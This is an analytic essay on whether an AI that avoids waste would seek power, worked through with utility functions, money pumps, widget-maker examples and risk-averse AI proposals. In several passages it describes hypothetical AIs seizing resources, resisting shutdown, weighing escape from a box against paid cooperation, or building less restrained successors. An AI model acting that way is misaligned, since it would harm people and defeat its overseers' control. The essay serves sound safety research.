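# What resource coherence implies about power-seeking, goal scope and time horizon

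## The argument from avoiding waste to seeking power

Resource coherence is a standard of efficiency for agents, meaning anything that chooses between actions, such as a shopper, a firm or a computer program. An agent meets the standard if it never uses more resources than it must to reach an outcome and never makes a series of trades that leaves it with a loss and nothing gained. The idea comes from economics and decision theory, where writers have long argued that sensible choices maximize expected utility because choosing otherwise risks pointless loss.

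Since about 2007, writers on the risks of artificial intelligence have borrowed that argument and extended it. They reason that a very capable AI system would not waste resources, so it would maximize expected utility, and would therefore seek power. Seeking power here means acting to gain or keep resources, options or control beyond what the system's present task uses. The step from maximizing expected utility to seeking power requires more assumptions than it seems to, and judging it takes a few terms from decision theory.

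### Preference, utility and expected utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* treats a preference as a comparison between options, and an agent's preference ordering is its ranking of all the options in some domain. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), the philosopher Adam Bales interprets preferences as facts about behavior, so an agent prefers A to B if it would choose A when it could have either. This interpretation suits machines because it requires no view about what goes on inside them.

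If an agent ranks outcomes consistently, an observer can give each outcome a number, called a utility, that is higher for outcomes the agent ranks higher. Utilities are not money or pleasure. Their units are arbitrary, so multiplying every utility by 9.2 leaves all the agent's choices unchanged, as Eliezer Yudkowsky points out in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017).

Expected utility brings in uncertainty. Bales starts from a bet on a fair coin that pays £10 on heads and costs £4 on tails. Its average payoff is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−4) = £3. Put utilities in place of pounds, and the agent's own degrees of belief in place of the coin's chances, and the result is the expected utility of an action a:

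EU(a) = Σ Cr(s) × U(a, s)

The sum runs over the possible states of the world s. Cr(s) is the agent's confidence that s is the true state, and U(a, s) is the utility of what happens if the agent does a in that state. An expected-utility maximizer picks the action with the highest total, or behaves as if it did, even if the formula appears nowhere in its code. It doesn't have to take every bet that makes money on average. An agent that needs its last £4 for the bus home can refuse the coin toss and still maximize expected utility, because the formula doesn't fix how much utility the agent gets from each pound.

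Mathematicians have proved that any agent whose preferences satisfy four conditions acts as if it were maximizing expected utility. Completeness means that, given any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that if it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then it ranks A at least as high as C. Continuity means that an agent with a middling option will trade it for a gamble between something better and something worse if the odds are good enough, and will keep it if they are bad enough. Independence means that if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble on A to a gamble on B when both carry the same chance of yielding some third thing instead. None of the four conditions refers to the future, or to money, energy or any other resource.

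### Dominated strategies and the money pump

The usual reason for expecting an agent's preferences to satisfy these conditions is that an agent that breaks them can end up following a dominated strategy. This is a plan that is worse than another available plan in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. In an example from Yudkowsky's essay, Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She swaps the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then 1 orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples, and ends with 5 apples and 1 orange. If she hadn't traded, she would have 3 more apples and the same number of oranges. So if she values apples at all, she did worse than she could have, however much she likes oranges.

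A money pump is a series of trades that leaves an agent with less than it started with, even though the agent finds each trade acceptable when it is offered. The classic example is an agent whose preferences run in a circle. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (AI Impacts, 2021) describes one that prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince, and a quince to an apple. Suppose it holds an apple and 10 dollars, a trader charges one dollar per swap, and swapping for a fruit it prefers is always worth more than a dollar to it.

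| Trade | Agent gives up | Agent receives | Dollars left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 10 |
| 1 | apple and 1 dollar | quince | 9 |
| 2 | quince and 1 dollar | pear | 8 |
| 3 | pear and 1 dollar | apple | 7 |

The agent has its apple back and is three dollars poorer. After two more rounds, it has one dollar left, which it spends on a quince.

This version works only on an agent that looks at each offer by itself. If the agent knows that exactly these three offers are coming, it can work out that once it had the pear it would pay for the apple, so accepting the pear would leave it with the apple and less money. It prefers the quince to that, so it stops there, having paid a dollar for a fruit it ranks above the one it began with. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), accepts this point and gives a version that works on an agent that plans ahead. The trader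 first offers to let the agent keep its apple for good if it pays a dollar. If the agent refuses, the trader offers a pear for the apple, free. If it refuses again, the trader offers a quince for the apple, also free. Reasoning backward, the agent sees that it would take the quince at the end. That makes the middle choice one between pear and quince, and it would take the pear. The opening choice is therefore between an apple minus one dollar and a pear, and the agent pays. It knew every offer in advance, yet it paid for an apple it could have kept for free by refusing all three.

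For Gustafsson that foreknowledge is essential. Losing money to someone better informed need not reveal any fault in an agent's preferences.

### The definition of resource coherence

Suppose that each plan p open to an agent leads to an outcome o(p) and uses up resources c(p). The agent is resource-coherent if it meets two conditions:

1. It never picks a plan p when another open plan q has the same outcome, o(q) = o(p), at a lower cost, c(q) < c(p). Where there are several resources, "lower" means less of at least one and more of none.
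2. It never accepts a series of trades that leaves it with fewer resources and no gain by its own standard.

The cost condition holds the outcome fixed, and the trading condition holds the gain fixed at zero, so neither bears on a choice between a modest outcome that needs few resources and a grand one that needs many. An agent that uses the least timber its goal requires is resource-coherent whether it wants one garden shed or enough sheds to cover a continent.

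The definition of resource coherence assumes that resources are worth something to the agent, but the importance of this assumption is easy to overrate. Losing a dollar hurts only an agent that has some use for it. AI Impacts makes this explicit for the fruit trader's customer, who wants fruit and can buy it with money. An expected-utility maximizer with no use for leftover money could burn it without losing any expected utility, so resource coherence is the stricter standard in this respect. But it adds only a tie-breaker, which is to choose the plan that uses fewer resources when two plans achieve the same thing. An agent can always follow that rule without ever trying to earn another dollar.

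One of Yudkowsky's examples helps separate avoiding waste from seeking power, though he uses it for another purpose. A hospital administrator named Robert has 100 million dollars and cares only about saving as many lives as possible, not about money. A liver transplant costs 1 million dollars and saves one life, while training nurses to insert central lines hygienically costs 10,000 dollars and saves an expected hundred. If Robert funds the transplant and skips the training, he pays a hundred times as much to save a hundredth of the lives. If he avoids such mistakes, an observer can infer a roughly consistent price per life from his decisions, say 500,000 dollars. The price is only rough because some options are too large or lumpy to fit the budget neatly. Coherence governs how Robert divides the 100 million. He would also like another million, but that is because he wants to save as many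 lives as possible, which Yudkowsky assumes in setting up the example. Yudkowsky himself stresses that the theorem doesn't determine which things to value or how much.

### How writers on AI risk use the argument

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the whole argument in a ten-minute talk in March 2008, published in transcript as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009). He uses "exploitation" to mean a loss of resources with no compensating benefit by the system's own values. His example is a traveler who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and who drives in circles until the fuel runs out. Markets and natural selection select against such flaws only where a competitor is already taking advantage of them. Omohundro argues that a machine able to inspect and rewrite itself would try to fix every flaw it had the resources to fix, and would therefore come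 to behave like the rational agent of economics. He then argues that such a machine would protect itself and seek to acquire space, time, matter and energy.

Laid out premise by premise, the argument runs as follows:

1. An agent that no one can represent as maximizing expected utility is liable to follow dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI will not follow dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently advanced AI will behave as an expected-utility maximizer.
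4. An expected-utility maximizer will gather resources and resist shutdown.

Only the first three lines are about coherence, and they have their own problems. Bales finds no money pump that forces an agent to satisfy continuity, and he notes Elliott Thornley's argument that none forces completeness on an artificial agent either. He also doubts that heavy investment in making AI competent would remove every exploitable preference. Company boards face fierce competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences even when no director's own preferences are circular. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom similarly argues that an agent with incoherent beliefs has little to lose from them if it expects no cunning bookmaker or doesn't bet, and that it may save some effort. The three lines probably support something closer to AI Impacts'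 conclusion that there is a pressure toward coherence of unknown and perhaps negligible strength.

But suppose the first three lines all hold. The fourth still doesn't follow. Bales makes the general point that learning that a system maximizes expected utility yields no prediction until one knows something about its utilities, because some choice of utilities will fit any behavior at all. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) likewise finds coherence uninformative without constraints on the utility function. So the fourth line needs extra premises, and it needs different ones for different parts, since it bundles together three claims:

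- The acquisition claim: the agent values getting more resources than it has.
- The scope claim: the agent cares about outcomes that are distant in time or spread widely over the world.
- The resistance claim: the agent acts to prevent others from stopping it or changing its goals.

The acquisition claim requires that more resources would make the agent better off by its own standard, and by enough to justify the effort of getting them. Neither condition is part of the definition of resource coherence. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) opens with the premise that better outcomes are usually possible with more resources, and it lists acquisition and efficiency as separate drives with separate reasons. The paper's chess-playing robot improves its search algorithm to be more efficient, but it robs banks because it could spend the money on chess books and tutors. The *MIRI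 Technical Research Agenda* (2014), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, also states that more resources help with nearly all goals. That may well be true, but it is a generalization about goals, and money-pump arguments don't support it.

The scope claim is missing a premise about the content of the AI's goals. Bales suggests in a footnote that a defender could argue that advanced AI will probably have goals that range over long times and large areas and are hard to satiate, and then derive the search for resources and survival from those goals. The resistance claim needs a similar premise, at least about time. Bostrom derives an interest in survival only for an agent whose final goal "extends some way into the future". The resistance claim also requires that the agent expect interference to set back its goals and have no stronger reason to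 accept it. Omohundro's robot resists being unplugged because an unplugged robot wins no games and because nothing in its utility function counts against harming the person who tries to unplug it.

The chess robot is dangerous only because of its goal, which is to win as many games as possible, with no limit, no deadline, and nothing else that counts. Suppose another program has to buy one train ticket by tonight. It knows the fares, has 50 dollars, and considers it equally good to have the ticket or to have its owner cancel the errand. It buys the cheapest valid ticket for 32 dollars and returns the other 18. It never overpays, and no trader can lead it through a cycle of trades that loses money, so it is as resource-coherent as the chess robot. Yet it has no use for more than 50 dollars, doesn't care what happens after tonight, and loses nothing by stopping if its owner cancels the errand.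 This example is enough to show that the definition entails none of the three claims. The example is simplified, though, since a program unsure whether its purchase went through might use the remaining 18 dollars to check repeatedly.

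## Using resources well and wanting more of them

The ticket buyer and the chess robot both avoid waste, but another 50 dollars would help only the robot. We can make that difference exact by looking at how the best result an agent can afford changes as its budget grows.

Let B be the budget, meaning the amount of some resource the agent has available. As in the definition of resource coherence, plan p leads to outcome o(p) and uses up resources c(p). The value of the budget is the utility of the best outcome the agent can afford:

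V(B) = max U(o(p)), over all plans p with c(p) ≤ B

When outcomes are uncertain, expected utility replaces U. Economists model consumers the same way. In *Consumer Theory* (Levin and Milgrom, 2004), the consumer maximizes utility while spending no more than total wealth. The marginal value of resources is the slope of V, or how much V rises when the budget rises by one unit.

Efficiency determines which plan the agent picks at each budget, but it barely constrains the slope of V. It implies only that V never falls as the budget grows, because the agent can still carry out every plan it could before. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) states this result for any planner whose old options stay available without added penalty, and adds that the best attainable value need not rise. Anyone arguing that an agent wants more resources therefore has to show that the slope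 is positive.

### Two widget makers

Suppose making a widget takes 3 units of a resource by an efficient method and 5 by a wasteful one. Agent A wants as many widgets as possible, while agent B wants 100 and has no use for more. If each agent's utility is the number of widgets it has a use for, V rises by one for every 3 units added to the budget. For agent A this holds however large the budget is, but for agent B V is flat beyond 300 units.

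| Budget | Agent A makes | Agent B makes | Agent B has left | 3 more units are worth, to A | 3 more units are worth, to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 1 widget | 1 widget |
| 300 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 1 widget | nothing |
| 600 | 200 | 100 | 300 | 1 widget | nothing |
| 1,200 | 400 | 100 | 900 | 1 widget | nothing |

Both agents are resource-coherent in every row, and neither ever pays 5 for a widget. But with a budget of 1,200, only agent A has any use for more. In the upper rows, where the budget is 300 or less, the two agents make the same number of widgets by the same method and spend everything they have. Someone who had watched them only at those budgets couldn't tell which would go on wanting more.

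The same gap appears inside a single agent that divides its resources among several uses. Omohundro's resource balance principle says that each part of a system should get resources until one more unit would add the same expected utility in every part. If one part would gain more than the others, the system can do better by moving resources to it. Suppose an agent has two parts, and the marginal value of resources in each is 10 minus the number of units already there. With 12 units, the agent gives 6 to each part, and one more unit would be worth 4 in either. With 20 units, it gives 10 to each, and one more would be worth nothing. The agent follows the principle in both cases, because the principle requires only that the marginal values be equal, and they can all be zero.

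In Yudkowsky's hospital example, the administrator's price of 500,000 dollars per life is the reciprocal of the slope of V. It implies that another million dollars would save about two more people. The price depends on how many patients the hospital could still save and what treating them costs, not on coherence.

Even a positive slope is not enough to make an agent go out and get resources, because getting them usually costs something. An agent gains by acquiring g more units only if

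V(B + g) − V(B) > k

where k is what the acquisition costs the agent, measured in its own utility. For agent A, 300 more units are worth 100 widgets, so it will take any job that sets it back by less than 100 widgets. For agent B with a budget of 1,200, the left side is zero, and no job that costs it anything is worth taking. Sienicki and Sienicki list some of the costs that k has to cover in practice: acquiring resources can take time, change the environment, and provoke responses from others that make the resources less valuable.

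### What agent B can afford to waste

Agent A's goal gives it a reason to avoid the wasteful method, since spending 5 per widget would get it 240 widgets instead of 400. Agent B needs only 100 widgets, so its goal gives it no reason to avoid waste. It could spend 500 to make them at 5 each and still have 700 left that it has no use for. It could also spend 3 per widget and burn the remaining 900. Neither plan serves its goal any worse, so only the tie-breaker in the definition of resource coherence rules them out.

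*Lecture 13* (Border, 2020) compares getting the most utility from a given amount of money with reaching a given level of utility for the least money. For agent A, the two tasks have the same answer. The most it can get from 1,200 units is 400 widgets, and the least it can pay for 400 widgets is 1,200 units. For agent B, the answers can differ. The least it can pay for its best result, 100 widgets, is 300 units, but any plan that yields 100 widgets for no more than 1,200 units also gives it the most utility it can get. Textbook consumers spend their whole budget because economists assume that some bundle very close to the present one is always better, which the lecture notes *Microeconomic Theory* call local nonsatiation.

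So there are two standards that someone might mean by "no waste":

- Weak no-waste: the agent never uses up resources in a way that leaves it worse off by its own standard.
- Strict no-waste: the agent never uses up more resources than its result requires, whether or not it has any use for what it would save.

Agent B can burn 900 units and still pass the weak test, because that test doesn't cover resources the agent doesn't need. We need the strict test and a tie-break to fail agent B for burning them. The choice of tie-break matters a great deal. An agent could choose the plan that uses up the fewest resources or the plan that leaves it with the most at the end. It could also have no tie-break and choose arbitrarily.

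With a fixed budget, spending the least and holding the most are the same rule, because agent B keeps whatever it doesn't spend. The two rules differ once a plan can bring in resources. Suppose agent B has made its 100 widgets and has 900 units left. Someone offers it 500 more units for free, and it also sees a job that would use up 20 units and bring in 50. Suppose too that the job affects nothing else agent B cares about.

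| Tie-break | Burn the 900? | Take the free 500? | Do the job? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend least | No | Optional | No |
| Hold most | No | Yes | Yes |
| None | Optional | Optional | Optional |

Under the rule of spending least, agent B can take the free 500 or leave it, since neither choice uses anything up. If collecting the 500 took even one unit of fuel, B would leave it. Under the rule of holding most, B takes the 500, does the job, and then looks for another job. It will never risk one of its 100 widgets for more resources, because a tie-break applies only between plans that are otherwise equally good. But once the widgets are safe, a huge number of plans are equally good, and the tie-break decides between them. An agent that wants 100 widgets and breaks ties by holding most will therefore gather resources without limit whenever this doesn't interfere with anything else it cares about,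 even if its designer meant it to be thrifty.

Resource coherence, as defined, only requires an agent to spend as little as possible, because the definition counts resources used up. If it counted net cost (spending minus income), agent B would have to take the job, since that would lower the cost of the 100 widgets from 300 to 270. People who argue that a system "won't waste resources" seldom specify which measure they mean, so a reader can easily accept that the system minimizes spending and end up believing that it also seeks more resources. Thrift can also be an agent's whole goal rather than a tie-break. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* describes an AI that aims to use as few resources as possible, and notes that this goal would limit its growth and power.

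Ties also determine how much one can conclude from the best-known mathematical model of resource-gathering. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models a universe made of separate regions. At each step the agent assigns resources to regions, and the resources determine what it can do there. The agent cares only about the final state of the universe, so effort and delay don't matter in themselves. A "cheap lunch", in the paper's terms, is a series of actions in one region that borrows some resources, returns them all, and yields something extra. For example, a solar panel eventually produces more energy than was used to make it.

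Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove two main results about a region whose state doesn't matter to the agent. Under Theorem 1, if a "cheap lunch" there is compatible with some best strategy, then at least one best strategy gathers resources from the region. Under Theorem 2, every best strategy does so if the extra resources also allow a better result elsewhere than the agent could get without them. Agent A meets this further condition at any budget. Agent B with 1,200 units doesn't, so only Theorem 1 applies to it, and this shows only that gathering would do no harm. Benson-Tilsen and Soares explicitly leave open which of several equally good strategies their agent picks. Yet in their informal summary, an agent takes any action that adds to its resources unless its utility function gives it a specific reason not to. That goes beyond Theorem 1 and amounts to the rule of holding most.

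Benson-Tilsen and Soares's toy universe illustrates the extra condition. Each region is a row of m bits, and the agent wants as many bits as possible to be 1 in the regions it cares about. It can burn any bit to get one unit of energy, and flipping a bit takes one unit. They show that the agent will burn all the bits, or all but one, in a region it doesn't care about, as long as at least m bits in the other regions start as 0. A region yields at most m units of energy, so this condition ensures that the agent has enough zeros to spend the energy on. If every bit elsewhere were already 1, the agent would have nothing to improve, and burning the region would be optional.

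### Resources as a measuring stick

Agent B's indifference to its leftovers is also a problem for the coherence arguments. If the fruit trader's customer has no use for money, its trades don't reveal a mistake. An observer who sees the customer pay to get its own apple back can conclude only that it either has circular preferences over fruit or doesn't mind having less money.

To rule out the second possibility, the argument needs something that works like money, which some defenders of coherence theorems call a measuring stick of utility. Amounts of it must add up, so that paying one dollar and then another comes to two dollars, and more of it must be better when everything else is equal. With both properties, an observer can work out what an agent prefers from what it will pay. These defenders acknowledge that the theorems implicitly assume the system wants more resources, at least as a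 means to something else.

If so, the acquisition claim is close to being a premise of the argument rather than its conclusion. The premise has a strong and a weak version. The strong version is that more resources are better for the agent at every level it could reach. This means that the slope of V is positive everywhere, so the agent's interest in acquiring more follows without any need for money pumps. Coherence adds only that the agent will be consistent about how it uses what it gets.

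The weak version is that the agent would be worse off if it lost some of its current resources. This is enough for a money pump to harm the agent, but it neither assumes nor implies that the agent wants to acquire more. Take agent B with a budget of exactly 300. If a trader tricks it out of 3 units, it loses a widget, so it has as much reason as agent A to avoid circular trades. If someone gives it 3 more, it gains nothing. Its V slopes upward just below 300 and is flat just above. The whole coherence argument can apply to such an agent even if it never seeks another unit. The argument therefore comes with a desire for more only on the strong version, which assumes that desire from the start.

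Some of the same defenders reply that no one needs to worry about a system that has no use for resources. A rock maximizes some utility function, such as one that rewards lying still, but it doesn't steer the world anywhere. Systems that do steer the world need money or energy to do it, and those that squander them won't steer it far. This reply has some force against an agent that burns its savings at random, though its proponents present it as an intuition, not a proof. It has less force against agent B when that agent follows the rule of spending least. Agent B reliably makes exactly 100 widgets, out of all the numbers it could have made with 1,200 units. An agent needs enough resources to hit a narrow target, but having more than enough may not help.

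*A Mathematical Theory of Value* (2026) more ambitiously builds the measure into the theory, using a scarce, conserved resource as the unit of value. Free energy (roughly, energy available to do work) is the natural physical candidate. The paper derives a tendency to gather resources from compounding, because goals that go along with capturing resources become dominant over time, whatever else they are about. This is a claim about which agents come to predominate. It would have to hold in the agents' environment, and it doesn't follow from any one agent being efficient.

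### Almost any goal

The best reply is to argue directly that agents have reason to acquire resources, rather than try to derive this from coherence. Omohundro does this when he claims that more resources help with "almost all goals". Agent B is consistent with that claim. With an empty account it can't make a single widget, and its first 300 units are worth as much to it as to agent A. It is hard to think of a goal for which no resource would be useful at any level. So anyone who knows only that an agent has goals in the world has reason to expect V to rise, at least at first.

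Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives this reply its clearest mathematical form. He describes an agent's position by the set of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible final outcome. He assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility and that its utility function is drawn at random, in a way that favors no outcome over any other and excludes only agents that are indifferent between all outcomes. He proves that if one position offers every lottery that another does and some more, a random agent is more likely than not to choose the larger set. The agent may still be indifferent between the two sets, because its favorite lottery may be in both.

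His stronger result rules out this indifference. It requires the larger set to surround the smaller one, so that the agent could start from any lottery in the smaller set and shift a little probability from any outcome to any other without leaving the larger set. If the agent starts from the best lottery in the smaller set and shifts a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more, it gets a better lottery that only the larger set contains. So the agent is practically certain to choose the larger set, and it will even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get it. Tarsney suggests that more money, energy or computing power could enlarge an agent's options in this way, but he calls the link tenuous because treating such resources as helpful for every possible end involves "quite a bit of idealization".

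This proof doesn't apply to agent B, even though its goal is one of those that could be drawn. With 1,200 units and a reliable machine, agent B can make its 100 widgets for certain, so it has no probability on a worse outcome to shift to a better one. One set of lotteries can surround another only if every lottery in the smaller set gives every outcome some chance of happening. Tarsney's stronger result is therefore about agents that, before they get the extra resources, can't rule out any outcome, including the one they like least. That may describe most real agents, since machines break and deliveries go missing, and a satiable agent that isn't sure of its 100 widgets may well want more than 300 units.

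As a claim about goals, the reply is probably right, and it gives anyone who knows little about an AI system's goals some reason to expect it to value resources. But it shows only that V rises over some range of budgets. The acquisition claim requires that, at the agent's current budget, one more unit would raise V by more than the agent would give up to get it.

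## Agents whose wants run out or weaken

Agent B's want runs out at 100 widgets. Other wants only weaken, just as an extra dollar means less to a rich person than to a poor one. Both kinds of agent can be fully coherent. Writers on AI risk disagree about whether such agents would be safe, since even a want that has almost run out may be reason enough to take what belongs to someone else.

### Satiation, bounded utility and diminishing marginal utility

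An agent is satiable if V, the value of its budget, stops rising beyond some point. Its marginal utility diminishes if each extra unit adds less utility than the one before. Its utility is bounded if it never exceeds some fixed number. Agent B's utility is bounded because it reaches a maximum and stays there. But a bounded utility can also keep rising toward its limit without reaching it, so that another unit always adds some utility, and utility can grow without limit even when marginal utility diminishes.

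| Utility of w units | Upper limit | Gain from the first 100 units | Gain from 100 more at w = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | none | 100 | 100 |
| √w | none | 10 | 1.5 |
| 1 − e^(−0.01w) | 1, never reached | 0.63 | 0.00003 |
| w up to 300, then flat | 300, reached at 300 | 100 | 0 |

Each row has its own scale, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

An agent that maximizes the expected value of any of these functions meets all four conditions for coherence, whatever the shape of the curve. Expected utilities are ordinary numbers, so the agent can compare any two options, and its ranking can't be circular. Continuity holds because changing the odds of a gamble moves its expected utility smoothly from that of the worse prize to that of the better one. For independence, consider a gamble that yields A with probability p and C otherwise, which has expected utility p × U(A) + (1 −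 p) × U(C). Replacing A with B doesn't change the second term, so the agent prefers the gamble on A exactly when it prefers A to B. In the first three rows, every lost unit lowers utility, so waste is a mistake by the agent's own standard. In the last row, the agent might waste its surplus unless it also breaks ties by spending the least.

Diminishing marginal utility also makes an agent risk-averse in resources. The agent with utility √w gets an expected utility of 0.5 × √100 = 5 from an even chance of $100 or nothing, the same as from a certain $25. So it would rather have $26 for sure than take the gamble, even though the gamble pays $50 on average.

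### Why "good enough" doesn't rule out grasping

Satisficing is a rule for choosing, not a shape of utility function. A satisficer picks any option that meets a threshold, which sets a minimum but no maximum. Suppose the threshold is 100 widgets, and the agent could run its own machine and make 100, seize the factory next door and make 10,000, or build a second AI that makes as many widgets as it can. All three options meet the threshold, and the rule doesn't rank them. An agent that picked among them at random would choose one of the last two, both of which are alarming, two times out of three.

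The third option worries Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In *Can we just make it lazy?*, part of the online resources for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine a very lazy person who sees an easy way to create a harder-working mind and hand all the work over to it. A lazy AI could do the same, or it could rewrite itself to be less lazy if that took little effort. They conclude that satisficing AIs "aren't a stable equilibrium".

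Also requiring the agent to use as few resources as possible helps only if it counts the right ones. An agent that counts only the resources it uses itself will build the servant. An agent that also counts what its servant uses will reject one that covers the county in widgets, but would still build one that made exactly 100 widgets using fewer resources than the agent would. The designer therefore has to specify whose resource use counts, which calling the agent "lazy" doesn't do. Forbidding resource-grabbing options outright is a separate remedy.

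Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that training could produce the right kind of laziness. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, they allow that developers could penalize an AI across many practice problems for doing more than a task needed, but they predict that this would give only "a surface patch". They argue that pushing the world in some direction is a simpler structure for planning than pushing it a little, not too hard, and never building anything that pushes harder. They also expect companies to avoid lazy AI because it would earn less. These forecasts about training and markets may be right, but they don't show that a coherent agent can't be lazy.

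### One want that never runs out

Yudkowsky and Soares's main objection is that an agent with many wants will never be satisfied if even one of them is insatiable. In *Can the AI be satisfied* they compare a person's need for oxygen with the wish for wealth or a better world. A diver whose equipment fails will fight to reach the surface, but almost nobody stockpiles oxygen at home. A person can always want more wealth or a better world, and so is never satisfied as a whole. The more complicated an AI's goals are, the more likely it is that at least one is insatiable.

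The earlier agent with two parts had no use for a 21st unit. If it gains a third part in which every unit is worth 0.01 forever, it has a use for any number of units, and V slopes upward everywhere.

Yudkowsky and Soares go further and conclude that the agent will prefer to spend all the universe's remaining resources on the unsatisfied goal. This follows only if the gain exceeds k, the utility the agent gives up to get those resources. If the third part gains 0.01 from every unit, a trillion units add 10 billion, far more than the agent would ordinarily give up to get them. But suppose the third part's utility approaches a limit, so that more resources can never add more than 0.01 in total. The third part is still insatiable, since more is always better. But the agent gains at most 0.01 by taking the whole universe, so it won't take it if doing so would set back its other wants by more than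 that. The objection is therefore very strong against an unbounded want, however faint, and much weaker against a bounded one.

A powerful AI might lose very little by taking more resources. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that people endanger chimpanzees without hating them, because people want land and wood and the chimpanzees are in the way. Sparing humanity would require an AI to give up a small amount of resources, so it would need some reason to do it.

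### Doubt that the job is done

Even an agent with a single modest goal may never be certain that it has achieved it. In Yudkowsky and Soares's example, an AI that wants only to paint one particular car red could still spend energy making extra sure that the car is red and setting up defenses to stop anyone from painting it blue.

Breaking ties in favor of the plan that spends least doesn't answer this objection, because a plan that adds even a billionth to the chance of success is slightly better, not tied. Agent B, which breaks ties this way, would therefore still spend its leftover 900 units on recounting its widgets if each recount made an error a little less likely.

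How far it would go depends on whether spending costs it anything. Suppose success is worth 1 and failure 0, and the chance of failure after spending r units is e^(−r), so that each unit cuts the remaining chance of failure by about 63 percent. Suppose also that each unit spent costs the agent c in utility. Its expected utility is then

1 − e^(−r) − c × r

The next bit of spending is worth e^(−r) per unit and costs c per unit. The agent stops spending when the two are equal, at r = ln(1/c). The exponential is a favorable assumption, so the table's last column shows the results if the chance of failure falls more slowly, as 1/(1 + r).

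| Cost per unit, c | Stops at r, if failure is e^(−r) | Stops at r, if failure is 1/(1 + r) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 30.6 |
| 0.000001 | 13.8 | 999 |
| 0.000000000001 | 27.6 | 999,999 |
| 0 | never | never |

In the middle column, making the agent give a thousand times less weight to resource use adds only 6.9 units of use, so even a tiny weight stops the agent early. In the last column, a tiny weight still stops it, but perhaps only after it has used far more than anyone would like. With no weight at all, it never stops in either case. Yudkowsky and Soares's objection is therefore correct for an agent whose utility depends only on finishing the job, but it fails for an agent that gives even slight weight to what it uses, if two conditions hold. Resources must reduce the agent's doubts quickly, and the weight must apply to everything it uses, including whatever it takes from others.

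Yudkowsky and Soares add a third reason an AI might use resources endlessly. It might have a goal with no deadline that it wants to protect until the end of time, perhaps against distant aliens. They also warn that a satisfiable AI might not be easily satisfied. If it needed a solar system, it might treat humans as competitors or as people who could build a rival AI, or it might wreck the Earth while gathering materials. These risks depend on how much the AI needs, and a limit as high as a galaxy would hardly restrain it in practice.

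### Settling for a sure payment

Some writers propose an agent that still wants more, but too weakly to gamble for it. In *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique*, an abstract for a 2011 conference on artificial general intelligence, Carl Shulman argued that very different utility functions nearly all lead to risk aversion in resources. An AI unsure of winning a conflict would then tend to accept a credible offer of cooperation, and designers could strengthen this tendency.

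The researcher Anna Salamon presented the idea in a short talk, *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, and called it joint work with Shulman, "mostly his". In her example, an AI confined to a box thinks that if it tries to escape, it has an 80 percent chance of taking over the universe and a 20 percent chance of being caught and shut down by its makers. Or it could cooperate and collect a reward. Suppose it wants copies of some genome, up to n copies. If a trillionth of the universe is enough for n copies, it will prefer a guaranteed trillionth to a 10 percent chance of everything. If n copies would fill the universe, it will take the gamble. A still larger n may make it cautious again. Its best hope would then be that unfamiliar physics gives access to resources far beyond the visible universe, but controlling ten times as much of the universe wouldn't make it ten times as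 likely to discover that physics.

Shulman's claim is compatible with Yudkowsky and Soares's, though both are about what most goals have in common. An agent's V can rise forever, but more and more slowly. So it may be true both that few agents ever have enough, as Yudkowsky and Soares claim, and that few would risk what they have for a chance at the universe, as Shulman claims.

Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill develop the idea in Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), published in June 2026 by a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. A note to *Risk-Averse AIs* credits Shulman's work of 2010 with exploring the idea in more detail and also lists Nick Bostrom's work of 2014 among its sources. The proposal is to train AI systems to have roughly this utility function, where w is wealth in dollars, including the present value of future pay:

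u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA, and the coefficient 0.01 sets its strength. Given a choice between $40 for sure and an even chance of $100 or nothing, the AI takes the $40, because its utility is 0.330 and the gamble's expected utility is 0.5 × 0.632 = 0.316. "Constant" means that wealth doesn't change such choices. If the AI already has w dollars, every e^(−0.01x) in the calculation is multiplied by the same factor, e^(−0.01w), which doesn't affect which option is better. The agent with utility √w, by contrast, accepts some bets when it is rich that it would turn down when it is poor.

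Now let the AI have goals that its developers never intended, and suppose it thinks a takeover would succeed with probability 50 percent and otherwise leave it with nothing. Utility can't exceed 1, so even the whole universe is worth at most 1, and the attempt is worth at most 0.5. Developers offer to pay the AI x dollars if it cooperates, and it thinks there is a 51 percent chance that they will keep their word. Cooperation is the better choice if

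0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5

This gives x > 100 × ln(51) ≈ 393.18, so $394 is enough. At the same odds, an AI that valued every dollar equally would require 98 percent of the universe. Thornley and MacAskill calculate that $394 in present value is about 10 cents a day if the AI discounts future pay at 10 percent a year, and they recommend paying much more than the minimum in case the estimates are wrong. In general, if p is the chance of payment and q the chance of a successful takeover, the payment must exceed 100 × ln(p/(p − q)).

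| Chance takeover succeeds, q | Chance of payment, p | Payment needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | $82 |
| 50% | 51% | $394 |
| 50% | 50.1% | $622 |
| 99% | 99.9% | $471 |
| 99% | 98% | no amount is enough |

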